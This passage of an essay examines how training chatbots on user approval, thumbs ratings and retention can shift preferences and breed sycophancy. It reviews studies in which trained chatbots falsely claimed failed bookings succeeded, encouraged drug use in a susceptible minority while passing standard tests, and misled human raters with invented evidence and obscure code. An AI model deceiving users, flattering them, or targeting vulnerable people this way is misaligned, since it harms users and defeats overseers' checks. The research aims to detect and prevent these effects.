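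The people in Kirk and colleagues' trial who came to like the AI less but want it more are harder to judge. They had used it for a month and knew what the conversations were like, so missing information doesn't explain the conflict between liking and wanting. Some may have valued the company even when they no longer enjoyed it much. Others felt neither happier nor better understood after the chats, and for them, declining enjoyment seems a better guide to what they would endorse than sadness at losing the chats.

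## Can a system change the preferences it is then trained on?

In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, people randomly assigned to warmer chatbots ended up with a stronger desire for AI companionship than those assigned to colder ones. Suppose a company asks these users what kind of chatbot they would like and trains its next model on their answers. The users may answer sincerely, but the previous model helped create some of the preferences they report.

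An *induced preference shift* is a change in what a person wants, caused by the system that learns from her. If such shifts happen, approval may rise because the system has become better at giving people what they want or because it has shifted their preferences toward what it provides.

### Higher approval without better answers

A system can raise its approval by changing what people believe, as when a chatbot wrongly convinces the café owner that her budget is complete. She still wants accurate advice, so pointing out the mistake could change her rating.

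A system can also change what people want. After months of praise, a user may dislike blunt criticism even when she knows it is correct, and giving her accurate information would not change that.

Or it can change who stays to give feedback. Suppose 50 users enjoy flattery and approve 90% of a chatbot's answers, while another 50 dislike it and approve 30%. The overall approval rate is 60%. If 40 of the people who dislike flattery leave, the rate becomes

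(50 × 90% + 10 × 30%) / 60 = 80%.

The rise occurred without anyone changing her mind or any answer improving. An A/B test would correctly show that the flattering version caused it, but the company would have to count the people who left to find out how.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines this problem in news recommendation. A recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories, for example, may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. It may also change its readers' beliefs, since people who have seen a fake news story tend to find it more accurate afterwards.

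The researchers built a simple simulation in which each article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much they liked the top article. The users would therefore change anyway, and the researchers tested whether the training method would make them change more. In one version, each recommender learned to predict the next click. In the other, 20 recommenders learned side by side, and every ten steps copies of the most accurate fifth replaced the least accurate fifth.

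With this extra selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and both the mix of users and their interests changed faster. The goal in both versions was accuracy. A recommender that learns only from its current prediction can't account for its effect on later users, but selection favours recommenders whose earlier choices happened to make their users predictable. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to make users more predictable *hidden* until a change in the training method lets the system act on it.

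Chatbot companies do something similar when they train a model on single answers and then launch whichever version brings the most people back. The comparison is only suggestive, because the simulated users followed a few fixed rules, but it shows why a developer can't rule out this kind of influence just by checking the training reward.

### Which taste should count?

The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. They write θ for a person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and R_θ for how she evaluates events in that state. Each action by the system can then affect both the world and the person, with probability

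T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

where a is the action, s and θ are the situation and her state before it, and s′ and θ′ are the situation and her state afterwards. The same answer can have one value under R_θ and another under R_θ′.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first one gives the system a reward of −100, but it also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, so each one after that gives a reward of 100. The system's total reward is zero after two steps and positive from the third.

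With different numbers, two steps are enough. Suppose a new user prefers candid answers. By her present taste, a candid answer is worth 1 and a flattering one −2. A single flattering answer changes her taste, after which flattering answers are worth 5 and candid ones −3. Over two days, the totals are:

| Answers on the two days | As she rates them each day | By her earlier taste | By her later taste |
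|---|---|---|---|
| Candid, candid | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | −6 |
| Flattering, flattering | −2 + 5 = 3 | −4 | 10 |
| No chatbot | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A system that maximises her daily ratings will flatter her, because the good rating on the second day outweighs the bad one on the first. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for systems that can permanently change a person. If the average reward after the change can be higher than any average the system could earn without it, a system that optimises over a long enough period will make the change.

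Judging both days by her earlier taste would avoid this, since candour then scores higher, 2 to −4. But it would also leave no room for her taste to improve. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user named Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would go on encouraging them even if he would otherwise have come to question them. And if a developer first measured Bob's preferences after he had become a conspiracy theorist, the system would try to keep him one.

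Acting on a person's earlier preferences can even make them miserable. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that acted on his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

Judging answers by the user's later taste would take account of what she learns from experience, but it would also reward the system for creating whichever taste is easiest to satisfy. Flattery would score 10 because she comes to like it, while candour would leave her taste unchanged and score 2. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF is close to this, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. This user's later taste deserves no extra weight, because she has only become used to praise and has learned nothing relevant.

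The safest rule is to satisfy both tastes. Carroll and colleagues call a system's behaviour *unambiguously desirable* if it is at least as good as the system doing nothing, judged by every taste the person could come to have. In the table, candour fails by the later taste and flattery fails by the earlier one. Giving one candid and one flattering answer also fails, because the pair is worth 1 − 2 = −1 by her earlier taste. The only option left is to have no chatbot, and the same is true for Bob.

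Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules, including one that uses the preferences a person would have developed without the system. Each either allowed influence that people might object to or was too cautious to be very useful. (Penalising a system for shifting preferences doesn't avoid the choice, because someone still has to decide which shifts count as harm.) Their examples are tiny and use invented rewards, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would. They also assume that the developer knows a person's possible tastes and how each action would change them, which no real developer does.

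### How far ahead does training look?

In the table, flattery is the better strategy only over two days. A system trained to get the best rating today would give the new user a candid answer, because given her present taste, that answer is worth 1 and a flattering one is worth −2. Much chatbot training rewards one answer at a time, so a model has less incentive to change a user's taste than the example might suggest.

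Training a system to look only one step ahead doesn't fully prevent it from influencing people. Some influence is rewarded immediately, such as convincing the café owner that her budget is fine. A system that looks one step ahead can also miss the harm its influence does later. Clickbait gets clicks right away but makes people trust the site less over time, which was one reason YouTube explored training its recommendations over a longer period. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of time span removes every incentive to influence people.

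### Treating susceptible users differently

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer repeatedly trains a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024 that already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the answers.

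In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, and training soon led it to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users talked about a harmful urge, such as returning to drugs, and approved when the chatbot encouraged it. In both settings, the chatbot gave harmful answers within a few rounds of training, although the original model almost never did.

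Most real people wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers made only some of the users susceptible and gave the chatbot a short description of each user. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while giving the others sound advice. It still did so when the descriptions left out that these users were gullible, because other clues were enough to identify them.

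A simplified calculation shows why a small minority can matter. Suppose 98 users out of 100 approve only of sound advice and 2 approve only of harmful encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals, giving everyone harmful encouragement gets 2, and giving each user the response they approve of gets 100. The approval rate rises only from 98% to 100%, so a developer could easily mistake the increase for an ordinary improvement.

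Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up as much as 75% of the training examples. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting, instead of lying to people, the chatbot learned to discourage them from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

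The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers decided what those users would reward. They argue that the result still matters as long as a small minority of real people would give such ratings, which is plausible. They also found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Those models also date from 2024, and today's are far more capable, which could make them better at recognising either a susceptible user or a harmful request.

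The study gives better evidence that training can exploit a weakness than that it can create one. The users with harmful urges already had them, and their conversations ended after one exchange. In the booking setting, the chatbot changed what people believed. Williams and colleagues came closest to changing what people wanted in a setting where users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The trained chatbot left out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. But the researchers call these users' ratings unrealistic, because those who made the harmful choice always enjoyed it. Training over as many as ten steps became unstable and produced no clear increase in harm.

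### Convincing people of wrong answers

Paid raters should be harder to target, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so a trick has to work on raters in general. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) investigated whether training would produce such tricks in two small models of the time, Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B.

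One model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. The researchers trained both with rewards meant to imitate human judgement, then asked people to judge the models' outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each story question and could consult the story. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

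| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, earlier human judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, votes on Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests for each problem | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. On the stories, the trained model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed the few tests people thought to try. The students spent slightly longer on it, averaging 558 seconds against 540. Approval rose because people were mistaken more often, so anyone who used it to measure quality would have thought the models had improved.

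In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a blog post for the 2026 ICLR conference, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how much this shows about ordinary RLHF. They set out to build on the study and noticed that the trained model answered with the same letter, A or B, almost every time. The code had cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so training could only improve how convincing an argument sounded.

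They then repeated one of the two story experiments with the full text and a newer model (Llama 3.1), and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it hadn't improved in the original. When they shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They say reward hacking was absent even then, by which they mean that accuracy didn't fall while the reward rose. But Wen and colleagues had mainly reported that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same, and this run doesn't rule that out.

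The original researchers replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that cutting texts short is common in popular training software, though the largest companies may be able to avoid it. They had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. This is a realistic problem, since people often approve summaries of reports they haven't read. But the original paper presented its training as standard practice and didn't mention either limitation. A model without access to the story can't learn to answer correctly.

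The critics didn't repeat the human judgements or the programming experiment. About 30% of the programming problems had also been cut short, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that result. The original study still shows that arguments shaped by an automatic reward can mislead real people who are trying to be accurate. It is much weaker evidence that RLHF will teach a model to mislead when it could earn the same reward by being right.

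### Sour grapes

These experiments mainly concern beliefs, where we can say that a flight wasn't booked or an answer was wrong. It is harder to say when a change in what someone wants has gone wrong. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour anyway. The fox has an adaptive preference, like those Sen feared in people with few options. Elster used the term only for preferences that adjust without the person meaning them to, which excludes deliberately learning to be content with less, as someone might before retiring on a small pension.

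A chatbot user could resemble the fox. A man who has moved to a town where he knows nobody may talk to a chatbot every evening and come to think that he never much liked parties. His ratings would show a strong preference for the chatbot, but if he would drop it as soon as he made a friend, those ratings mainly reflect his lack of alternatives. The chatbot may have played no part in his isolation at first, but it would share responsibility if it encouraged him to turn down invitations.

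All preferences are shaped by something. The café owner may want a café because her grandmother ran one, and she may value candour because she grew up with a blunt father. If outside influence disqualified a preference, developers would have none to learn from. Even the setting in which they ask has an influence. Ghafouri and colleagues, for example, describe raters who form a preference only while answering. A usable standard therefore has to distinguish between kinds of influence.

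### Marks of illegitimate influence

One proposed mark is deception. The person gives the booking chatbot a thumbs-up because she thinks she has a ticket, but anyone who can see the error message knows she doesn't. Her approval depends on a false belief the chatbot gave her, and that is enough to meet this test whether or not the chatbot intended to deceive her.

Omission is harder to judge. A chatbot that praises the café and leaves out the rent may not say anything untrue. We could call it deceptive to leave out something the person would obviously want to know, but every answer leaves out a lot, and people disagree about what is obvious. A system could also win Bob over using only carefully selected, accurate reports of real conspiracies.

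Another mark is that the influence *bypasses deliberation*, meaning it changes someone without giving her a reason she could weigh. Repeating a false headline until it seems familiar does this. So does a chatbot that tells a lonely user how sad it will be if he logs off. He can't easily weigh the claim as a reason to stay, because it works by making him feel guilty.

But people acquire many harmless tastes without deliberating. Someone may come to love a song because a café plays it every morning, and nobody thinks the café has wronged her. Bad influence can also work through deliberation. The readers in Wen and colleagues' study thought about the model's arguments and checked them against the story, and the invented evidence misled them because they took it seriously.

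A third proposal is to ask whether the person would reject the change once she learned how it came about. Suppose the café owner learns that her chatbot praises her because people who get used to praise give higher ratings. If she says she would rather have had honest advice, her earlier thumbs-up is poor evidence of what she wants. This test leaves the decision to her and needs no general theory of which influences are bad.

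It gives the wrong answer when the influence has also changed how the person judges. Bob, once converted, might be grateful to the system for opening his eyes. Carroll and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant finds that calming her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up content, and might stay content even if someone explained what had happened, but she would have been horrified at the time she made the original request.

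We could require the approval of both the earlier and the later Alice, but that brings back the strict rule that excluded almost everything. The test can also be too severe. A man who learns that he took up jazz to impress a girlfriend may be embarrassed and lose interest in it for a while, even though she did nothing wrong.

Each mark misses some cases, so it seems best to treat any one of them as a warning rather than require all three. Deception is the easiest to check because a developer can compare the chatbot's claims with the facts. The other two depend on what went on in the user's mind, or on what she would say if she knew more.

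### Teachers and advisers change people too

A defender of training on feedback can reply that good influence also changes preferences. A child who hates her first piano lessons may love playing a year later. Her ratings could follow the same pattern as Bob's, −100 at the start and 100 afterwards, yet most of us would think the teacher had done her a favour. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence in their model seem desirable. They also note that changing people is much of the purpose of a tutoring system or a therapy chatbot.

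The reply is right that a developer shouldn't try to keep users unchanged. If a chatbot explains why a lender will ask about rent, and the café owner starts to prefer answers with figures, none of the three marks applies. Krueger and colleagues likewise don't want to prevent changes that result from good arguments or evidence. They generally favour giving a system no reward for changing preferences, rather than rewarding it for keeping them fixed. That would leave the chatbot free to persuade the café owner.

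But the reply doesn't show that approval measures whether the influence was good. Training on approval would reward the chatbot as much for teaching the café owner to need praise as for teaching her to value figures. We can judge a piano teacher by listening to her pupils play, whether or not they have come to enjoy the lessons. For the café owner's taste for praise, the nearest equivalent is how well the café does, and her thumbs-up contains no information about that.

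## Which criticisms of engagement apply to RLHF?

Most critics of engagement have a returning user in mind, so it isn't obvious which of their criticisms apply to paid raters. For example, a chatbot can teach a user to need praise only if she keeps using it, whereas a paid rater chooses between two answers to a stranger's question and then moves on to someone else's. The table applies six of these criticisms to paid comparisons, users' thumbs ratings and retention.

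| Criticism | Paid comparisons | User thumbs | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse | Partly: no habit, but quick judgements | Yes: one tap in the mood of the moment | Yes: habit can bring people back |
| Lack of alternatives | Partly: two answers, which may both be poor | Yes: usually one answer | Partly: depends on what else the user has |
| Self-selection | Partly: the company picks the raters | Yes: few users vote | Little in an A/B test, more over time |
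| Missing knowledge of outcomes | Yes: raters never find out | Mostly: users tend to vote early | Partly: users may find out before returning |
| Influence by the system | Partly: a single answer can mislead | Yes: also over many conversations | Yes: attachment raises the measure |
| Absent authorisation | Yes, for the people who use the model | Yes: a tap approves an answer | Yes: returning approves nothing in particular |

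The criticism that engagement reflects impulse applies least to RLHF. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, moreish feeds keep people watching, but a pair of answers can't keep a rater longer than her task requires. She still has to work fast, as PRISM's participants did, and noticing a friendly opening takes less effort than checking a stranger's budget. A user's thumbs-up can be just as hasty. Retention involves a more deliberate choice, unless it has become a habit.

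A rater also compares two answers, while most users see only one. But if both answers flatter the café owner, the rater has to choose a flattering one. Returning users compare the product with everything else they could do, but a man who knows nobody in town may have few other options. The collective trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found on Instagram seems less of a worry with chatbots, since few people need one just because their friends use it.

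In RLHF, the company recruits its raters, so enthusiasts can't dominate the data as they can with thumbs or hearts. The raters may still differ from the company's customers. An A/B test of retention represents customers better because it counts everyone in each group, including those who never react to anything. But over several versions, people who dislike the product leave, so later tests no longer include them.

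Paid comparisons are weakest at measuring how a chatbot's advice turns out. A user who runs code or sends an apology that the chatbot wrote may learn that it was bad, and she can then complain or stop using the product. The rater never learns what happened. Retention can therefore contain information that RLHF lacks, although a returning user is judging the whole product and may have forgotten which advice was bad.

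Wen and colleagues' experiments showed that a model's answer can mislead a rater, but the model doesn't have months to change what she wants. With a user, it has the chance to do both. Retention is the most vulnerable of the three signals, since a chatbot that makes people sad to leave will bring some of them back whether or not it helps them.

None of the signals amounts to authorisation from the people the model will affect. Raters have at least agreed to do their job, but they may not know which standard to apply. Coyne notes that OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether raters should apply company policy, their own values or their community's. If raters choose differently, the data will mix all three, and presenting the result as the public's choice would be dishonest.

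### Do raters reward agreement?

A rater with no habit and no stake in the conversation might still prefer answers that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), using 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public rater data. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model using only these labels predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices in pairs it hadn't seen, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

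Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature made more than about a six-percentage-point difference to an answer's chance of being preferred. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

An answer that agrees with a user deserves to be chosen when the user is right, for example when the café owner correctly says that rents have risen in her town. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones in three datasets of human choices. In the first, the Anthropic data, paid workers chose as if they had written the requests themselves. The second came from votes on Chatbot Arena. The third, Community Alignment, came from people in five countries and was designed to study diverse values.

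The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | Anthropic's raters | Chatbot Arena's voters | Community Alignment's raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
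| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the answers being compared were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, Anthropic's raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time and Community Alignment's about 52%. Much of this preference was for answers that agreed with people who were right.

The last row supports the defenders of paid comparisons. Arena's voters strongly favoured answers that validated a user's wrong view of a quarrel or a moral question, while paid raters hardly favoured them. As the stakes rose from low to high, the overall preference for agreement fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points among Anthropic's raters but grew from 7.8 to 16.3 among Arena's voters.

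The three groups judged different questions and answers, so differences between the people may not fully explain the results. A language model also decided which claims were invalid. It agreed with human labels about 92% of the time in two checks, but calling someone's view of a quarrel invalid is itself a normative judgement. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object more generally in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy doesn't evaluate how people perceive the answers.

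Paid raters can also reward a false answer because they don't know better. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote or collected 266 misconceptions. For each one, they asked workers to compare a persuasive answer that endorsed it with an answer that corrected it. The misconceptions were supposedly other people's, and the workers couldn't look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot.

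A rater who shares a user's mistake may prefer answers that agree with it, without wanting to flatter the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that this makes it riskier to let people judge answers to their own prompts, because the writer of a mistaken prompt is sure to share the mistake. If so, a developer that replaces raters with users would get judges who know what they wanted from the answer but are less able to notice their own mistakes.

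### What training does with a small preference

A preference for agreement among raters need not make the trained model more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues worked out when it does. Because RLHF scales each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), agreement with a false claim becomes more common if

average of e^(r/β) over agreeing answers > average of e^(r/β) over correcting answers.

Under light optimisation (a large β), the group of answers with the higher average reward becomes more common. Under hard optimisation (a small β), a few very high scores can decide which group does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting model agrees with the café owner's mistake half the time. Every correcting answer scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, but the tenth is very charming and scores 5, so agreeing answers average 0.5. With β at 10, training lowers the rate of agreement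 from 50% to 49%. With β at 1, training raises it to 85%, because the model learns to give the charming answer.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a mistaken user higher than correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large samples increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

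This may help explain the mixed results from 2023. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 to pick answers, those answers repeated users' errors less often. But as Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning, it repeated users' errors more often and tailored its feedback more to what users said they liked.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim. In the example with β at 1, a penalty of about 1.76 would return agreement to 50%. They prove that the penalty prevents an increase in such agreement while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't test it in training. The developer would need a reliable way to detect agreement, which can be as subtle as leaving out the rent. The penalty would also leave whatever sycophancy the starting model had.

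### How much of the blame belongs to raters?

A model may already be quite sycophantic before it is trained on preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models, using three benchmarks. After supervised training on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

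Other results depend on what the researchers count as sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, distinguish following a claim in the question from abandoning an answer when the user objects. Every base model they tested followed claims in the question, giving more weight to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's. But when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models they could measure mostly kept their answers, while all the post-trained models gave in more often. This was already true after supervised training. Preference training then made models give in more often in one family, OLMo 2, and less often in another, Tülu 3.

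In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that sycophancy emerged in OLMo 3 at the preference stage of training. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect on it, although the same filtering worked for other unwanted behaviours. They also found that a student model can pick up a teacher model's habit of agreeing from preference pairs that look neutral. A model can therefore learn flattery from such pairs even if nobody preferred a flattering answer.

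These studies weaken the claim that raters cause most sycophancy, but they don't rule out raters as a cause. Yang and colleagues point out that stronger models wrote many of the example answers, and that those models had already gone through preference training. Human approval may therefore have influenced the answers at an earlier step that nobody outside the companies can see. The models studied were also small, so larger ones may behave differently.

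Some sycophancy appears without any further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues added a one-paragraph description of the user before the user's message and found that 14 models endorsed unwarranted claims more often, by an average of 7 points. A developer that stopped using thumbs data would still have to deal with this kind of sycophancy.

### Votes on a public leaderboard

Arena falls between paid comparison and ordinary use. Because its voters don't know which models they are comparing, attachment to a particular chatbot should have little effect on their votes. But they choose to take part, bring their own questions and follow no guidelines. Their strong preference for responses that validate invalid moral claims suggests that the comparison format alone doesn't stop voters from rewarding agreement.

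Arena's organisers have tried to correct for presentation with *style control*, which adds differences in length and formatting, such as headings and lists, to the formula that turns votes into scores. Like the correction for length in rater data, it can discard something people valued. It also doesn't remove the effect of flattery, which doesn't depend on formatting. A correction for agreement would have to distinguish welcome agreement from harmful agreement, so someone would have to decide which claims were true.

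*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by a team that included researchers at Cohere, reported that some large companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Arena and published only the best score. This can raise a score by luck alone. If ten equally good versions have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Arena's organisers replied that any developer may submit more versions, and that a company isn't treated unfairly when another chooses to run more tests.

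That reply is reasonable about fairness between companies. New votes after a release should also lower a score that was high by luck, but they won't lower one that was high because voters like being agreed with, since the new voters will like it too. A company that tests many versions and keeps the favourite is optimising for votes even if it never trains on them, much as OpenAI's A/B tests favoured a flattering version of GPT-4o.

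### Feedback in the user's own words

A user's next message, such as "You forgot the rent", can show a developer what was wrong with an answer, which a thumbs-down doesn't. But Liu and colleagues found that training on the content of such messages helped only with short questions, and that its usefulness depended heavily on the quality of the user's original request. If the café owner first asked only for "thoughts on my plan", her complaint may concern something she never mentioned, and an answer rewritten to satisfy her would be a poor example of how to answer other people's requests.

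Objections are also ambiguous. If the café owner writes "I don't think that's right" after a correct warning about rent, a simple rule would record the warning as a failure. Training on many such replies could teach a chatbot to give in when challenged. Yao and colleagues found that post-trained models already do this. A developer therefore has to judge whether the complaint was justified, which requires evidence beyond the user's reaction.

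### Does AI feedback escape the problem?

Loneliness and habits of returning don't affect the ratings of a model that judges answers by written principles. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for such feedback, since it might avoid passing on raters' biases. Written instructions can help. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation that Claude 2's reward model was scoring, and the reward model then chose less sycophantic answers.

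But principles can reward agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading rubrics for 20 attractive values, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model with each rubric, and again with one that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the original rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained with the opposite rubrics. The original rubrics led to more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points.

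The experiment shows how a company could train a sycophantic model without asking users what they liked, just by writing "be supportive" and letting a model fill in the details. It doesn't show that AI feedback usually makes models sycophantic, because the researchers picked values likely to cause trouble, and 20 randomly chosen ones gave results in both directions.

Coyne describes Constitutional AI as a mixture of roles. The designers choose the principles, so their judgement guides the training. The model that applies the principles draws on how words like "harmful" are used in the text it learned from. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, an outside body, such as one chosen to be representative, writes the principles. This gives the result a better claim to authority, though the model still has to interpret the principles.

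Someone must also check the judge, usually by comparing its decisions with people's. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did part of their check with 99 cases that five experts had discussed and settled. Careful agreement among five experts is probably better evidence of whether a claim is false than thousands of hurried choices. It is less clear why the experts' taste should count for more than a nervous woman's own when she shares her café plan with a chatbot and the question is how warmly it should treat her.

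The main advantage of written principles is that, if the company publishes them, outsiders can read and dispute them, which they can't do with a preference hidden in a million comparisons. However, Lambert points out that because commercial training is closed, outsiders can't check whether a model's behaviour follows from the specification its developer gave to raters. Publishing the principles also doesn't mean users have consented to them, since most will never read the document.

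### When an answer can be checked

Much of the dispute disappears when a program can check the result. If the café owner asks for her monthly costs, a reward for the correct sum doesn't depend on her mood, what a rater noticed or how charming the answer was. Shapira and colleagues note that if a checker rewards wrong answers, someone specified the check badly, and an engineer can fix it without asking what people really want. Permission is still an issue if the developer took the exercises from private conversations.

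An automatic check is useful only if it covers what matters to the user. A program can confirm that a budget adds up even if the budget leaves out rent, and it can't settle whether someone should take a risk. Training on checkable problems may also affect how a model handles problems that can't be checked. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most, from 81.8% to 93.5%, during training on verifiable rewards, after preference training.

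## Which signals come closer to what people want on reflection?

When no program can check an answer, a developer still has to learn from people, but it can use more careful methods than a thumbs-up button. A genuine preference lasts, holds up when the person learns the relevant information, and doesn't come from illegitimate influence by the system. Most proposed remedies help with only one of these conditions, and some address consent instead.

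### Asking twice and allowing "no preference"

The easiest remedy is to test whether a preference is stable. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some items for raters, changing one thing each time. Showing the same pair of answers a week later helps detect guesses. Rewording the question detects preferences that depend on the wording, and swapping the two answers detects raters who favour whichever comes first. A developer can also check whether a rater takes a similar position on different questions about the same value.

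One kind of check is not enough to tell whether a rater's choices reflect real preferences. Suppose a rater has a real preference on 60% of the pairs and picks the first answer on the rest. If the developer repeats the pairs with the answers in the same order, she agrees with herself every time. If it swaps the answers, she agrees with herself only 60% of the time. A rater who picks the longer answer whenever she has no preference would pass both checks.

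Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving more consistent raters more influence on the reward model. The simplest version would weight each rater by c, the share of repeated comparisons on which she gives the same answer. But someone who guesses at random has a c of about 0.5, so she would count half as much as a perfectly consistent rater. A weight of 2c − 1 would give her no influence. For a rater who guesses at random only when she has no opinion, this weight equals the share of pairs on which she has an opinion.

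Any such weight also reduces the influence of her real opinions. A "no preference" button avoids this, because she can mark the pairs that leave her indifferent, and the developer can train on them as ties. Tired raters may press the button to avoid reading, so the developer should include some pairs in which one answer is obviously better. The developer can't simply recruit a more reliable kind of person, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency.

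It is still unclear whether these checks produce better reward models. They also don't help when a rater overlooks the café's rent every time.

### Surveys and user controls

Social media companies have more experience than chatbot developers of asking users what they want. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on the workshop of platform experts that Milli and colleagues mentioned. Five of the seven platforms there used surveys about individual posts, asking, for example, whether a post was worth the user's time. Users have to stop and judge the post, so their answers come closer to endorsement than clicks do, though the survey doesn't give them information they lacked. Platforms usually show these surveys to a random sample, so they also reach people who never press a feedback button.

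Users answer surveys about very few posts, so platforms train models to predict their answers for the rest. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow bell curves, then given two posts, such a model would pick the one a user rates higher about 56% of the time. Even weak predictions can make a difference across many posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to help rank political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

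Survey answers depend heavily on the question. People respond differently to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" This lets a company try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial decision. Cunningham and colleagues report that former Facebook employees have claimed the company chose the "good for the world" question because its answers matched other measures of misinformation. A question chosen that way mainly supports a judgement the company has already made.

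The researchers knew of no clear public evidence for the experts' view that these surveys improve retention. General questions about satisfaction or well-being are harder to use, because even large ranking changes usually move the answers too little for an experiment to detect.

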